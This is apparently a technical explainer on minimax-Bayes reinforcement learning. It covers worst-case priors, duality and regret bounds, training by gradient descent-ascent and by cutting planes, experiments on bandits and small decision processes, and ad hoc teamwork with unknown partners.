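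The agent has to be able to randomise for this game to have a value. Among the three deterministic policies, the lowest worst-case regret is 6, but the opponent can still force a regret of at most 3.6 by moving first. Kleine Buening and colleagues conjectured that the game generally has no value when the agent must be deterministic.

Memory matters for a similar reason. An agent that flips a coin at the start of an episode and then always goes left or always goes right has to remember which it chose. If the agent stays in the same state, no memoryless policy can reproduce that behaviour. The theorem therefore doesn't automatically cover memoryless policies, or neural networks that can represent only some adaptive policies.

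With Bayes-optimal regret as the payoff, the game has no value because the outcome depends on who commits first. If the opponent announces β first, the agent plays the Bayes-optimal policy and its Bayes-optimal regret is zero by definition. If the agent commits first, the opponent picks the worst single environment, and the best the agent can achieve is the ordinary minimax regret, which is positive whenever two environments have no optimal policy in common. In the example, the regret is 0 when the opponent commits first and 3.6 when the agent does. Maximising Bayes-optimal regret against an agent that always responds perfectly would therefore give a trainer no guidance about the prior, because every prior would score zero.

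### The best response to the worst prior

For a fixed β, the oracle's average utility doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so the policy that maximises utility also minimises Bayesian regret. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore has the lowest Bayesian regret possible under β. Maximising over β and using the existence of a value gives

max over β of L(π*(β), β) = min over π of max over μ of R(π, μ).

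If an agent knows the prior and responds optimally, its worst Bayesian regret over all priors equals the minimax regret. A trainer can therefore search for the worst-case prior by computing best responses, if computing them is feasible.

The best response the search returns may not be robust, as in the earlier problem of guessing 0 or 1. Here, left and safe are both best responses when A has probability 0.4, with a Bayesian regret of 3.6. But each alone has a worst-case regret of 6, no better than the policy trained on the uniform prior. A deterministic best response always exists, so an optimiser may find the right prior but still return a policy that isn't robust.

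As in Wald's theory, the minimax policy is always among the best responses to the worst-case prior. Its Bayesian regret under that prior is at least the value of the game, because every policy's is, and at most the value, because its regret in each environment is no higher than that. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) uses the same argument for an experimenter deciding when to stop collecting data and which of two options to adopt. Swapping the names of the two options leaves the problem unchanged, so the paper can assume that it leaves the worst-case prior unchanged too. This kind of symmetry greatly narrows the search for a prior.

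If only one policy is a best response to the worst-case prior, it must be the minimax policy, as in Joo's treatment problem. In finite problems, however, the Bayes-optimal utility consists of flat pieces, and the worst-case prior often lies on an edge between them, where two or more policies tie. The trainer then has to find the right mixture of those policies as well as the right prior.

### How learning changes the prior

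The agent in the example acts only once, so it never uses what it learns. Suppose instead that it acts twice in the same environment and sees its reward after the first action. Going left or right reveals the environment, because the reward differs between A and B. The agent can then choose the best action in the second round. Safe gives a reward of 4 in both environments, so it reveals nothing.

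An agent that starts by going left has a total regret of 0 in A and 6 in B. One that starts by going right has 10 in A and 0 in B. The minimax agent goes left first with probability 0.625 and right first with probability 0.375, which gives a total regret of 3.75 in both environments. The worst-case prior probability of A falls from 0.4 to 0.375. Under this prior, starting with left or right gives a Bayesian regret of 3.75, while any policy that starts with safe has at least 7.

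The agent no longer chooses safe, even though that was its most common choice in the one-round game. If there were only one round, safe would be the unique best response to the new prior, with a regret of 3.5. But a second round makes information valuable, and choosing safe reveals nothing about the environment. An agent that repeated its one-round mixture without learning would have a total regret of 7.2. The minimax regret stays at 3.75 no matter how many more rounds are added, because the agent can always learn the environment from its first action.

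The opponent in the two-round utility game chooses the same prior, 0.375 on A, but the agent uses quite a different mixture, going left first only 12.5% of the time. This guarantees a total utility of 11.25 in both environments. The two objectives can therefore require different policies even when they lead to the same training distribution.

### Infinitely many environments

A range of friction values gives infinitely many environments, so the finite theorem doesn't cover it. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version. The environments' parameters must lie in a compact set, which for lists of numbers means a closed and bounded set. Regret must be bounded and, for each policy, vary continuously with the parameters. The opponent may use any prior over the set, and the agent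 may randomise over policies.

States and actions can be continuous under these conditions. The proof relies on the set of all priors over a compact set being convex and compact, and on Bayesian regret being linear in the prior and in the agent's mixture. Bongole and colleagues also extend the finite theorem to random rewards, so the agent no longer needs to know the reward function.

The continuity requirement is easy to meet when there are finitely many states and actions and the rewards are known. A policy's utility over a fixed horizon is then a polynomial in the transition probabilities, so it varies continuously with them. The theorem therefore covers the set of all possible transition functions, as long as the opponent can choose any prior over them.

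The environment may also change during an episode. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) derives the corresponding equality for bandits whose parameters vary over time, where the opponent picks a prior over sequences of parameters. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) gives a version for a broad class of interactive problems under mild technical conditions, but notes that such theorems are more delicate when the learner gets only partial information.

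Kleine Buening and colleagues left open what happens when the opponent can choose only from a restricted family of priors, such as Dirichlet products. A Dirichlet distribution is a standard smooth prior over a list of probabilities that sum to 1, and a Beta distribution is the case with two outcomes. A Dirichlet product assigns an independent Dirichlet prior to the next-state probabilities for each combination of state and action. Researchers like these priors because they are easy to update after each observation.

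The theorem of Bongole and colleagues doesn't answer this question. The family of Dirichlet products isn't convex, because the average of two Dirichlet products is usually not a Dirichlet product. It isn't compact either, because a Dirichlet prior can be arbitrarily close to certainty without reaching it.

For Bayesian regret, a small example shows that the restricted game does not always have a value. An agent starts in a state with no reward and chooses between two actions. The first moves it to a state with reward 1 with unknown probability p, and the second does so with unknown probability q. Otherwise, the agent stays where it is. The episode ends after the agent collects the reward.

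- Suppose the opponent moves first and chooses independent Beta priors with means m and n, where m is at least as large as n. An oracle earns the larger of p and q, which is never more than p + q − pq. By independence, the oracle's average is at most m + n − mn. The agent can earn m by taking the action with the higher mean, so its Bayesian regret is at most n(1 − m), which is never more than 1/4.
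- Suppose the agent moves first. It must take one of the actions with probability at most 1/2. The opponent makes that action almost certain to succeed and the other almost certain to fail, and the agent's regret is then at least 1/2, or as close to it as the opponent likes.

The two orders of play give at most 1/4 and exactly 1/2, so the game has no value. The opponent wants exactly one action to work, without the agent knowing which. Independent priors can't express this, because under them p carries no information about q. An unrestricted opponent can give each of the two environments probability 1/2, which makes both orders of play give 1/2. This prior resembles Joo's worst-case prior, which has one point for each treatment that could be best.

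The utility game does have a value under Dirichlet products when the agent knows the rewards, but the opponent's strategy leaves the agent nothing worth learning. The opponent picks the state whose best available reward is lowest and makes every action lead there with probability close to 1. An agent that always takes the highest-reward action in its current state gets at least that reward at each step, whatever the transitions, so the order of play makes no difference.

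A trainer can still search for a bad prior among Dirichlet products, and the result may be useful for training. But the Bayesian regret under that prior is no longer guaranteed to bound the agent's worst-case regret. In the example, the regret under that prior is 1/4, while the worst case is 1/2. Letting the opponent use mixtures of Dirichlet products closes this gap, because a mixture of sharply concentrated ones can approximate any prior over a finite set of environments.

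Some restrictions on the opponent still leave the game with a value. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis proposed limiting the opponent to priors under which some statistic of the environment has a given mean. If there are finitely many environments, this constraint is linear, so an average of two permitted priors is also permitted. The game still has a value because the set of permitted priors is convex and compact.

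### From Bayesian bounds to worst-case bounds

Mathematicians call the equality between the two orders of play duality, and they use it to prove worst-case guarantees indirectly. Suppose that for every prior β, some policy designed for β has a Bayesian regret of at most K. Then an opponent who moves first can cause a regret of at most K. If the game has a value, the minimax regret is also at most K, so a single policy has a regret of at most K in every environment, or arbitrarily close to K if no policy achieves the minimum. This is often easier than a direct proof because the policy designer knows the prior.

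Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, used this method for problems in which a learner sees only a signal after each action, which may not reveal the loss. Their minimax theorem requires only that the number of actions is finite, and the opponent needs only priors with finitely many possible sequences of outcomes. For a bandit with k actions and n rounds, in which the opponent fixes all the losses in advance, they proved that the minimax regret is at most √(2kn), half the best earlier bound. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the new bound is about 447.

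Bongole and colleagues did the same for several reinforcement learning problems. For a bandit with k actions and T rounds, they obtained a worst-case bound of order √(kT log k), which exceeds the known lower bound by a factor of only about √(log k).

However, the argument doesn't produce the policy. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) points out that having a good algorithm for each prior doesn't provide one for an opponent whose prior the learner doesn't know. In that book's problems, a learner has to find the minimum of an unknown convex function in d dimensions, and duality gives a regret bound of order d^2.5 √n, up to logarithmic factors. The first polynomial-time algorithm whose regret grew only as √n had a bound of order d^10.5 √n and was too complicated to implement in practice. A later algorithm matched the duality bound up to logarithmic factors.

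Posterior sampling is an algorithm that starts with a prior over environments. Before each episode, the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the optimal policy for that environment throughout the episode, and then updates its beliefs. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) proves that this method achieves the best possible rate of Bayesian regret under every prior. With S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, its total Bayesian regret is of order √(SAH³K), ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with K.

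Earlier proofs either gave a weaker rate or made assumptions about the prior, for example that what happens in one state carries no information about another. Goo and Hong allow any correlations in the prior. They start from the fact that, given everything the agent has seen, the environment the agent samples has the same probability distribution as the true one. The best achievable utility is therefore the same in both on average, and the agent's expected regret in an episode is the expected amount by which its policy does better in the sampled environment than in the true one. They then show that this difference shrinks as data accumulate.

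No method can improve on this rate against every prior, because researchers had already constructed a prior over hard environments under which every algorithm has regret of order √(SAH³K). The upper bound is weaker for short runs because of its extra term of order S²AH². If we ignore constants and logarithms, that term is larger than the main one for about the first 100,000 episodes with 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps per episode. The result assumes that the agent can sample exactly from its beliefs and plan perfectly in the environment it draws.

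By duality, this implies that for any finite set of such environments, some policy achieves regret of the same order in all of them. Specially designed algorithms already had worst-case guarantees of this kind, so the main new result is that a simple method does as well on average whenever its prior is correct.

Posterior sampling with one fixed prior doesn't have the worst-case guarantee. In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) studied a bandit with two actions and two possible models of the rewards. They constructed cases where the prior gives the true model a small probability p and the regret over T rounds is of order √(T/p). Reducing p from 1/2 to 1/200 multiplies √(T/p) by ten.

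The choice of prior matters less when the agent has a very long time to learn. Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, studied Bayes-optimal agents that face the same decision repeatedly and value future rewards almost as much as present ones. They proved that average regret per period approaches zero as patience increases, at a rate that holds for all possible parameters at once. The result holds for any prior whose density stays within fixed multiples of a Dirichlet product's density, so the prior need not be close to the worst-case one.

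Learning can still fail under some priors. Fudenberg and He give a bandit example in which the prior puts positive probability on a single point and, for one possible truth, every optimal policy chooses an inferior action forever. Their positive result also requires that the agent can try every action again in each period. An agent may lose this ability by entering a state it can never leave, and in short episodes even a recoverable mistake uses up much of the available time. A worst-case prior can offer the most over an ordinary smooth one in these cases.

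## Computing the worst-case prior, and what it looks like

With two environments and three actions, a little algebra gives the worst-case prior. Larger problems need an algorithm that searches over priors and policies together, and Kleine Buening and colleagues propose two. One takes small steps that improve the policy and make the prior less favorable to it. The other repeatedly rules out possible priors until few remain.

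### Reweighting a list of policies

Androulakis and Dimitrakakis began in 2014 with a simpler problem, in which the agent chooses from a finite list of N policies and there are finitely many environments. They used the weighted majority algorithm, a standard method for deciding how far to trust each of several advisers. Every policy starts with a weight of 1, and each round has three steps:

1. The agent divides the weights by their sum to get a mixture of policies.
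2. The opponent picks the prior β under which this mixture has the lowest expected utility.
3. The algorithm multiplies the weight of each policy π by 1 + ℓU(π, β), where the learning rate ℓ is at most 1/2.

Utilities must lie between −1 and 1, so we can divide all the payoffs in the example with left, right and safe by 10. An equal mixture of the three then earns 0.47 in environment A and 0.33 in B, so the opponent picks B. With ℓ = 1/2, the weights become 1 for left, 1.3 for right and 1.2 for safe.

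With a suitable learning rate, the agent's total utility over K rounds is at most 2√(K ln N) below that of the best single policy against the same sequence of priors. For 1,000 policies and 10,000 rounds, the gap is at most 0.053 per round. Because the opponent responds perfectly in every round, the average of the agent's mixtures has a worst-case utility within 0.053 of the value of the game. The average of the opponent's priors is just as close to being a worst-case prior.

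This is a strong guarantee, but the algorithm has to store a weight for every policy. For an agent with five states, two actions, five decisions and a known starting state, a deterministic adaptive policy has to specify an action for each of the 781 sequences of states the agent might see. There are therefore 2^781 such policies, or about 10^235. The bound is still manageable, because ln N is only 541, but storing that many weights is impossible. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis also considered a version that avoids evaluating every policy in every round, but its regret bound grows linearly with the number of policies, and they judged it impractical.

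### Gradient descent-ascent

Kleine Buening and colleagues replace the list with a single policy that has adjustable parameters. Their main algorithm is stochastic gradient descent-ascent, which lowers the Bayesian regret L(π, β) by changing the policy and raises it by changing the prior. It needs two gradients. With finitely many environments, they are

∇_π L(π, β) = −Σ β(μ) ∇_π U(π, μ)

and

∂L/∂β(μ) = R(π, μ).

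The gradient with respect to the policy contains only utilities because the oracle's utility doesn't depend on the policy. The gradient with respect to the prior is the list of the policy's regrets, one for each environment, because adding probability to an environment adds regret in proportion to the policy's regret there.

One iteration goes as follows:

1. Sample M environments from the current prior and run the current policy in them.
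2. Estimate the policy's gradient from these episodes, and change the policy's parameters to reduce the regret. This is an ordinary policy-gradient step.
3. Raise the prior weight of each environment in proportion to its estimated regret.
4. Project the weights back onto the set of valid priors, because after step 3 they no longer add up to 1.

After a set number of iterations, the algorithm picks one of them at random and returns its policy and prior.

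Suppose the agent in the running example starts by choosing left, right and safe with equal probability, and the prior gives A and B probability 1/2 each. The agent's regret is 5.33 in A and 2.67 in B. With a step size of 0.03, the weights rise to 0.66 and 0.58. Projection then subtracts 0.12 from both to reach the nearest valid prior, 0.54 and 0.46. If the subtraction made a weight negative, the projection would set that weight to zero and adjust the others. At the same time, the policy's probability of going left rises slightly to 33.7%, and its probability of going right falls to 33.0%.

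The prior has moved towards A, although the worst-case prior gives A a probability of only 0.4. An untrained agent often goes right, which is a serious mistake in A. Early in training, the prior shifts towards environments where the current agent does badly, and these may be very different from the ones that are hard for a well-trained agent.

Step 3 also needs the best achievable utility in each environment. Dynamic programming can compute it when the trainer knows the transition probabilities and there are few states. In larger environments the trainer has to estimate it, and any error in the estimate causes an error in the prior's gradient.

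### Chasing in circles

The algorithm doesn't return its final policy, because the last iteration may be one of the worst. Let q be the probability that the agent goes left, with safe as its only alternative, and let b be the prior probability of A. The Bayesian regret is then

6b(1 − q) + (1 − b)(2 + 4q),

and the solution is q = b = 0.4. If the agent goes left more often than this, the prior moves towards B. The agent responds by playing safe more often, the prior moves back towards A, and the cycle starts again.

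With exact gradients and a step size of 0.01 for both players, each iteration moves (q, b) about 0.5% further from the solution. A pair that starts 0.1 away spirals outwards and reaches the edge of the allowed range after about 280 iterations. But the average over each loop stays close to the solution, so averaging helps in simple games like this one.

Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, analysed a version of gradient descent ascent in which the minimising player takes much smaller steps than the maximising player. In the training game, the policy is the minimising player, so it changes slowly enough for the prior to keep up. The policy's gradient then roughly reflects the environments that are currently worst for it.

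Their theorem applies to any objective f(x, y) that is smooth, concave in y, and limited in how fast it can change with x, as long as y comes from a convex and bounded set. It allows f to have many valleys in x. The Bayesian regret fits this description when there are finitely many environments, because it is linear in the prior, and a linear function is concave. The theorem concerns the function

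Φ(π) = max over β of L(π, β),

which is the policy's highest regret in any environment. With exact gradients, the algorithm comes within a tolerance ε of a stationary point of Φ after a number of iterations of order 1/ε⁶. With noisy gradients the order is 1/ε⁸, so halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 256.

A stationary point is usually a place where a function is flat, but Φ has kinks where one environment takes over from another as the worst. The absolute value |x| has the same difficulty. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at its minimum, so no point near the minimum looks nearly flat. Lin and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version of Φ called the Moreau envelope:

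Φ_λ(x) = min over w of [Φ(w) + ‖w − x‖²/(2λ)].

They count x as nearly stationary if the gradient of this envelope at x has length at most ε. Φ itself then has a slope of at most ε, in the appropriate sense, at some point very close to x.

When two environments are almost equally bad for the agent, a tiny change in the policy can make the worst-case prior jump from one to the other. Lin and colleagues therefore prove that the regret under the current prior stays close to the highest regret on average, rather than that the prior itself stays close to the worst one. This is possible because a small change in the policy changes Φ only slightly.

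### What the guarantee covers

Kleine Buening and colleagues checked the conditions of this theorem for a policy with a separate parameter for every combination of history and action. A softmax rule turns the parameters into probabilities, so that each action's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its parameter. For a fixed horizon T and |A| actions, they bound the number of iterations by a quantity of order

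|A|³T⁶ [(T⁴ + σ²)/ε⁶ + 1/ε⁴] max(1, σ²/ε²),

leaving out factors that depend on the starting point. Here σ² limits the variance of the gradient estimates. For long episodes the bound grows like T¹⁰, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by about 1,000 even if the gradients become no noisier. The number of parameters grows exponentially with the horizon as well.

The derivation treats the mixed second derivatives of the regret, with respect to both the policy and the prior, as zero, which seems to be a mistake. They usually aren't zero, because the gradient with respect to the prior is a list of regrets, and those change with the policy. In the example with q and b, this interaction causes the spiral. Including these derivatives adds at most T²√n to the smoothness constant for n environments. The theorem still applies, but the number of iterations then also depends on n.

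A bigger limitation is that a policy may be stationary, with a slope near zero, and still be far from minimax. For example, a softmax agent that goes left 99.9% of the time and otherwise plays safe has a worst-case regret of almost 6, compared with 3.6 for the minimax policy. Softmax probabilities barely respond to parameter changes when one action dominates, so the slope of the agent's worst-case regret is below 0.006. The policy would therefore pass a stationarity test with a tolerance of 0.01.

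The guarantee also covers only the policy. Lin and colleagues note that the maximising player's choice may still change a lot when the minimising player has nearly settled, so the returned prior may not be a worst-case prior. For games that are convex for the minimising player, they suggest a second run in which the maximising player takes the small steps. The regret isn't convex in the parameters of a softmax policy, so this isn't guaranteed to work here. The trainer can still check the returned policy and prior by computing the upper and lower bounds they give on the minimax regret.

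Kleine Buening and colleagues prove nothing about neural policies. If there are finitely many environments, the theorem would extend to a network that met the same smoothness conditions, but it would guarantee only a stationary point of that network's worst-case regret.

In practice, the step sizes may not need to differ as much as the theory suggests. For exact gradients, the theorem requires a ratio of order 1/ε⁴. Lin and colleagues trained image classifiers against an opponent that distorted the images, using a step size for the opponent only 20 times the classifier's. On three standard datasets, this beat a method in which the opponent took 20 steps for each step of the classifier. Their problem was easier in one respect, because the opponent always had a single best response.

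### Adjusting a Dirichlet prior

For infinitely many environments, Kleine Buening and colleagues use a product of Dirichlet distributions as the prior, because they can't list a weight for each environment. With five states and two actions, this prior has 50 parameters for the algorithm to adjust, one for each combination of state, action and next state.

The gradient relies on a standard identity:

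∇_α L(π, β) = average of R(π, μ) ∇_α ln β(μ),

where α stands for the parameters of β and the average is over environments drawn from β. The trainer can estimate it by sampling environments. For one state and action, let μ_j be the probability of moving to state j in the sampled environment, and let α_j be the corresponding parameter. Then

∂ ln β(μ)/∂α_j = ψ(Σα) − ψ(α_j) + ln μ_j,

where Σα is the sum of the parameters for that state and action, and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Under a Dirichlet distribution, the average of ln μ_j is ψ(α_j) − ψ(Σα). The formula therefore measures how far ln μ_j lies above its average. The update for regret is

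α_j ← α_j + δ R(π, μ) [ψ(Σα) − ψ(α_j) + ln μ_j],

with step size δ. An opponent that minimises utility uses U(π, μ) in place of the regret and a minus sign in place of the plus.

Suppose an action either succeeds or fails, and the prior for its success probability is Beta(1, 1), the uniform distribution. Then ψ(2) − ψ(1) = 1. If the sampled environment has a success probability of 0.9 and the agent's regret there is 2, an update with step size 0.1 changes the parameters to 1.18 and 0.74. The prior mean rises from 0.5 to 0.61. Each update shifts the prior towards the sampled environment, and the shift is larger when the regret there is higher. If every environment had the same regret, the shifts would cancel out on average.

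The convergence theorem doesn't apply, because the regret is generally not concave in the Dirichlet parameters. Jorge (2023), in *Priors and uncertainty in reinforcement learning*, describes the results for these priors as purely experimental and lists a theory for them as future work. Grover (2022), in *Efficient Bayesian Planning*, also leaves convergence for particular families of priors and policies open.

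### Cutting away priors

The second algorithm works only for finitely many environments and needs a way to compute the Bayes-optimal policy for any prior, but it converges to the worst-case prior itself. At each step it picks a prior β′ near the centre of the remaining candidates, computes the Bayes-optimal policy π′ for β′, and evaluates the regret of π′ in every environment.

Any other prior β with L(π′, β) < L(π′, β′) can't be the worst case. An agent facing β could use π′, so the lowest regret achievable under β is below the lowest achievable under β′. The algorithm discards all such priors at once. Because L(π′, β) is linear in β, the boundary of the discarded region is flat.

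With two environments the method amounts to repeated halving. Here are four queries for the running example, where b is the probability of A:

| Queried b | Best response | Its Bayesian regret | Priors discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Left | 6(1 − b) | b above 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Right | 10b | b below 0.25 |
| 0.375 | Safe | 2 + 4b | b below 0.375 |
| 0.4375 | Left | 6(1 − b) | b above 0.4375 |

The remaining interval, from 0.375 to 0.4375, contains the worst-case prior, 0.4. The last two queries also return left and safe, which the trainer still has to combine in the 40:60 mixture.

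With more environments, the algorithm estimates the centre of the remaining region by taking a random walk inside it. A result by Dimitris Bertsimas and Santosh Vempala implies that, with high probability, each cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume. Ten such cuts leave at most (2/3)¹⁰ of the original volume, or about 1.7%.

Volume can be a misleading measure when there are many environments. The priors over 16 environments form a 15-dimensional set, and a region of the same shape with 1.7% of its volume is still 76% as wide. Halving the width would take about 26 cuts at the guaranteed rate, and reducing it to 1% of the original would take about 170. That is a modest number of queries if each one takes little compute.

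For adaptive policies, each query takes a lot of computation. Grover describes the standard exact method, which builds a tree of possible futures from the current state and prior. The tree branches for every action and every possible next state, and the method updates the agent's beliefs by Bayes' rule at each branch. It then works backwards from the end of the episode to find the best action at every point. The tree grows exponentially with the horizon, so the method works only for short episodes.

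An approximate best response may be good enough. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider a restricted set of policies that, for every prior, contains one within ε of the best. If the opponent finds the worst prior against this set, the lowest regret an unrestricted agent can achieve under that prior is within ε of the minimax regret. The prior may still be far from the true worst-case prior unless regret falls off sharply around its peak. If a constant c measures this sharpness, the distance between the two priors is at most √(ε/c). With ε = 0.01 and c = 1, the bound is 0.1.

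### The worst prior for a two-armed bandit

Kleine Buening and colleagues began their experiments with Bernoulli bandits, in which each action, or arm, pays 1 with an unknown probability and otherwise pays 0. Play continues forever, but a reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. The Bayes-optimal policy for these problems can be computed efficiently and always chooses the arm with the highest Gittins index. An arm's index depends only on that arm's prior and results so far.

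They first fixed the prior of one arm and varied the other's. Regret was typically high when the two priors had about the same mean, and it seemed to peak when they were identical. It also rose as the Beta parameters got smaller, meaning that the agent knew less at the start. An opponent can therefore increase regret by choosing similar priors that leave room for a large real difference between the arms.

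They then let both priors vary. With γ = 0.9, the worst-case prior was approximately Beta(0.8, 0.8) for each arm, which is close to uniform but slightly favours extreme probabilities. Under this prior, the payoff probabilities of the two arms differ by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.33 under the uniform prior. The worst-case parameters increased with the discount factor and the number of arms, which concentrates the prior around 1/2.

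The least favourable prior for estimating a coin's bias also concentrates around 1/2 as the number of tosses grows, but it is already peaked there at ten tosses, where it is Beta(1.58, 1.58). Ten tosses are comparable to a discount factor of 0.9, which gives all the rewards together the weight of ten undiscounted steps. The difference between the coin and bandit priors makes sense given the two losses. A fair coin is the hardest to estimate, but two fair arms cause no regret because either choice is right. The bandit opponent needs a gap between the arms that is hard to detect in the time available. A patient agent detects large gaps early, so the opponent has to use smaller ones. The effect of extra arms probably has a different cause: if many arms have widely spread payoffs, the agent soon finds one that is almost as good as the best.

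At this discount factor, the worst-case prior is so close to uniform that policies trained on the two priors should behave almost the same way. The search covered only independent Beta priors, so the regret under Beta(0.8, 0.8) may be lower than the true minimax regret.

### Small sets of random processes

The next experiment used cutting planes on decision processes with random transition probabilities. The agent started each five-step episode in state 1 and received a reward of 1 whenever it took the first action in the last state, and nothing otherwise.

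With two processes, the minimax policy had equal regret in both, so its regret was the same under every prior. Two other policies were also best responses to the worst-case prior, but each did better than the minimax policy on one side of that prior and worse on the other. This is the same pattern as with left, safe and their mixture, but here the agent learns as it goes. The differences were small, with regrets plotted on a scale up to 0.3 in an episode that could earn at most 4.

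Kleine Buening and colleagues also plotted the regret of posterior sampling, which draws a process from the prior and follows the optimal policy for it. With two processes, its regret is

b(1 − b)(r + s),

where b is the prior probability of the first process, r is the regret in the first process of the policy that is optimal for the second, and s is the regret the other way round. This curve always peaks at b = 1/2, wherever the worst prior for a Bayes-optimal agent may be. In the running example, the peak is 4 at b = 1/2, while the Bayes-optimal agent is worst off at b = 0.4. So the worst-case prior for one learning algorithm need not be the worst for another, and a trainer should search with the kind of agent that will actually be used.

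A larger test used five sets of 16 random processes, with a discount factor of 0.9. For each set, Kleine Buening and colleagues computed the minimax policy and the best response to the uniform prior, and compared their worst-case regret. The minimax policy had to do at least as well by definition, but it did significantly better, even though the processes weren't designed to make the other policy fail.

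Jorge compared the minimax policy with the uniform-prior policy on priors lying between the uniform prior and the worst-case one. The minimax policy had lower regret on all of them except those very close to uniform. Both regrets change linearly along a straight path between the two priors, so they can cross only once. Because they cross close to the uniform prior, the minimax policy loses little when the uniform prior is correct and gains much more when the worst-case prior is correct.

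This isn't guaranteed. In the running example, the policy trained on the uniform prior always goes left. As b falls from 0.5, this policy has lower regret than the minimax policy until b reaches 0.4, where the two are equal. Below 0.4, the minimax policy has lower regret. Whether a robust policy gives up only a little performance depends on the set of environments, and a trainer can find out by evaluating both policies in each one.

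Random transition probabilities also mean that every state can lead to every other, so these experiments don't include irreversible mistakes, where a worst-case prior might help most.

### Five states and a thousand steps

The last experiment was closer to ordinary reinforcement learning, with five states, two actions and a horizon of 1,000. The opponent could choose any product of Dirichlet distributions as the prior. Exact solutions were infeasible, so Kleine Buening and colleagues used gradient descent-ascent with a softmax policy that depended on the history. They compared three policies: the approximate minimax policy, a best response to the uniform prior, and a best response to the approximate worst-case prior.

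They evaluated each policy under six priors. Four were the uniform prior, the worst-case prior and two blends of them. The fifth was roughly uniform over deterministic environments, in which an action always has the same result in a given state. The sixth put all its probability on Chain, a standard test problem where the agent has to pass up small immediate rewards to reach a larger one at the end of a row of states. The plots included the mean, the median and the 99.9th percentile of the results, which covers very rare failures.

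Taking all six priors together, the minimax policy was the most robust. It was more robust even than the best response to the worst-case prior, which was trained on the hardest prior the algorithm had found. Theory predicts that this can happen in small finite games, and it seems to happen in this much larger problem too. The practical lesson is to keep the policy that developed alongside the changing prior, rather than save only the final prior and train a new agent on it.

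The evidence is still limited. The game may have no value when the opponent can choose only Dirichlet products, so there may be no exact solution for the algorithm to approach. Gradient training can also stop at a poor policy, and this, rather than the priors, may explain some of the difference between the three policies. Six priors are also a small sample of the possible ones. The deterministic environments and Chain are probably the best test among them, because none of the three policies was trained for either prior.

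## Unknown teammates as unknown environments

An agent can know every detail of its environment and still not know how its teammates will behave. A warehouse may combine robots from different manufacturers, and a self-driving car shares the road with human drivers. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines ad hoc teamwork as the problem of designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Michael Bowling and Peter McCracken introduced the idea in 2005, and Peter Stone and colleagues defined it formally in 2010. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) treats ad hoc teamwork as a minimax-Bayes problem, with a prior over partners instead of environments.

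### A partner is part of the environment

*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-step task in which two agents each fetch one of two objects and succeed only if they fetch different ones. An agent that fetches the second object succeeds with probability 0.9 if its partner fetches the first 90% of the time, but with probability 0.2 if its partner does so only 20% of the time. To the agent, these two partners are two environments with the same actions but different chances of success.

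In general, if the agent takes action a and the partner takes action b with probability π_b(b | h) after history h, the agent faces the transition probabilities

P_σ(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) π_b(b | h),

with the sum running over the partner's actions. If the partner has a memory, its contents become a hidden part of the state. The agent can often work out during an episode what kind of partner it has, just as it can work out which maze it is in.

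Villin and colleagues call each possible team a scenario, written σ. It specifies how many members are copies of the trained policy and which other policies make up the rest. In the self-play scenario, every member is a copy. A two-player game with ten possible partners therefore has eleven scenarios. The utility U(π, σ) is the average total reward per copy of the agent, and the definition of regret stays the same.

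### Building a population of partners

A prior over partners needs a list of partners. For their main experiment, Villin and colleagues train ten in advance and give each a slightly different reward. Their formula for partner i simplifies to

own reward + (1 − λ_i) × the other players' rewards.

A partner with λ = 1 is selfish, and one with λ = 0 values the others' rewards as much as its own. Each partner's λ is drawn from between −0.2 and 1.2, so some partners care slightly more about their teammates than about themselves, and some would slightly prefer their teammates to do badly. A second parameter, between 0.1 and 2, multiplies the resulting reward whenever it is negative, which makes partners more or less averse to losses. The partners train in separate groups of two, three and five, so each group can develop its own habits.

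Villin and colleagues describe this way of generating partners as arbitrary, and they study how to weight the partners once they exist. The choice of partners still matters a great deal, because a worst-case prior can only reweight the partners it is given. For example, if none of them ever blocks a doorway, no prior will prepare the agent for a partner that does.

### Training against the worst mix of partners

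The game again has a maximin-utility version and a minimax-regret version, with the opponent now choosing a prior over scenarios.

Villin and colleagues carry over the theorem that such a game has a value when the list of partners is finite. Their proof works for teams with one copy of the agent but has a gap for teams with several, because it assumes that the utility of a randomised policy is the average of the utilities of the deterministic policies it mixes. In the fetching task, every deterministic policy fails when paired with a copy of itself because both fetch the same object, but two copies that flip separate coins succeed half the time. The maximin policy still has, by definition, the best worst case on the training list, but it may no longer be a best response to its worst-case prior.

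They look for solutions using gradient descent-ascent with two changes. When a team has several copies of the agent, every update also changes the agent's teammates, which can make learning unstable. So only one copy uses the current policy, and the others use slightly older versions, which are treated as fixed partners. In the cooking experiments, the algorithm also picks a scenario at random 5% of the time. Otherwise it could stop sampling a scenario and have no recent estimate of how well the agent does there. With eleven scenarios, each gets at least 0.45% of the episodes.

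### When is utility a safe objective?

Estimating regret takes a lot of training here. In the cooking experiments, Villin and colleagues train a separate policy for 10 million steps to find the best possible score in each scenario. The eleven scenarios require 110 million steps in total, compared with 40 million for the policy they want to learn.

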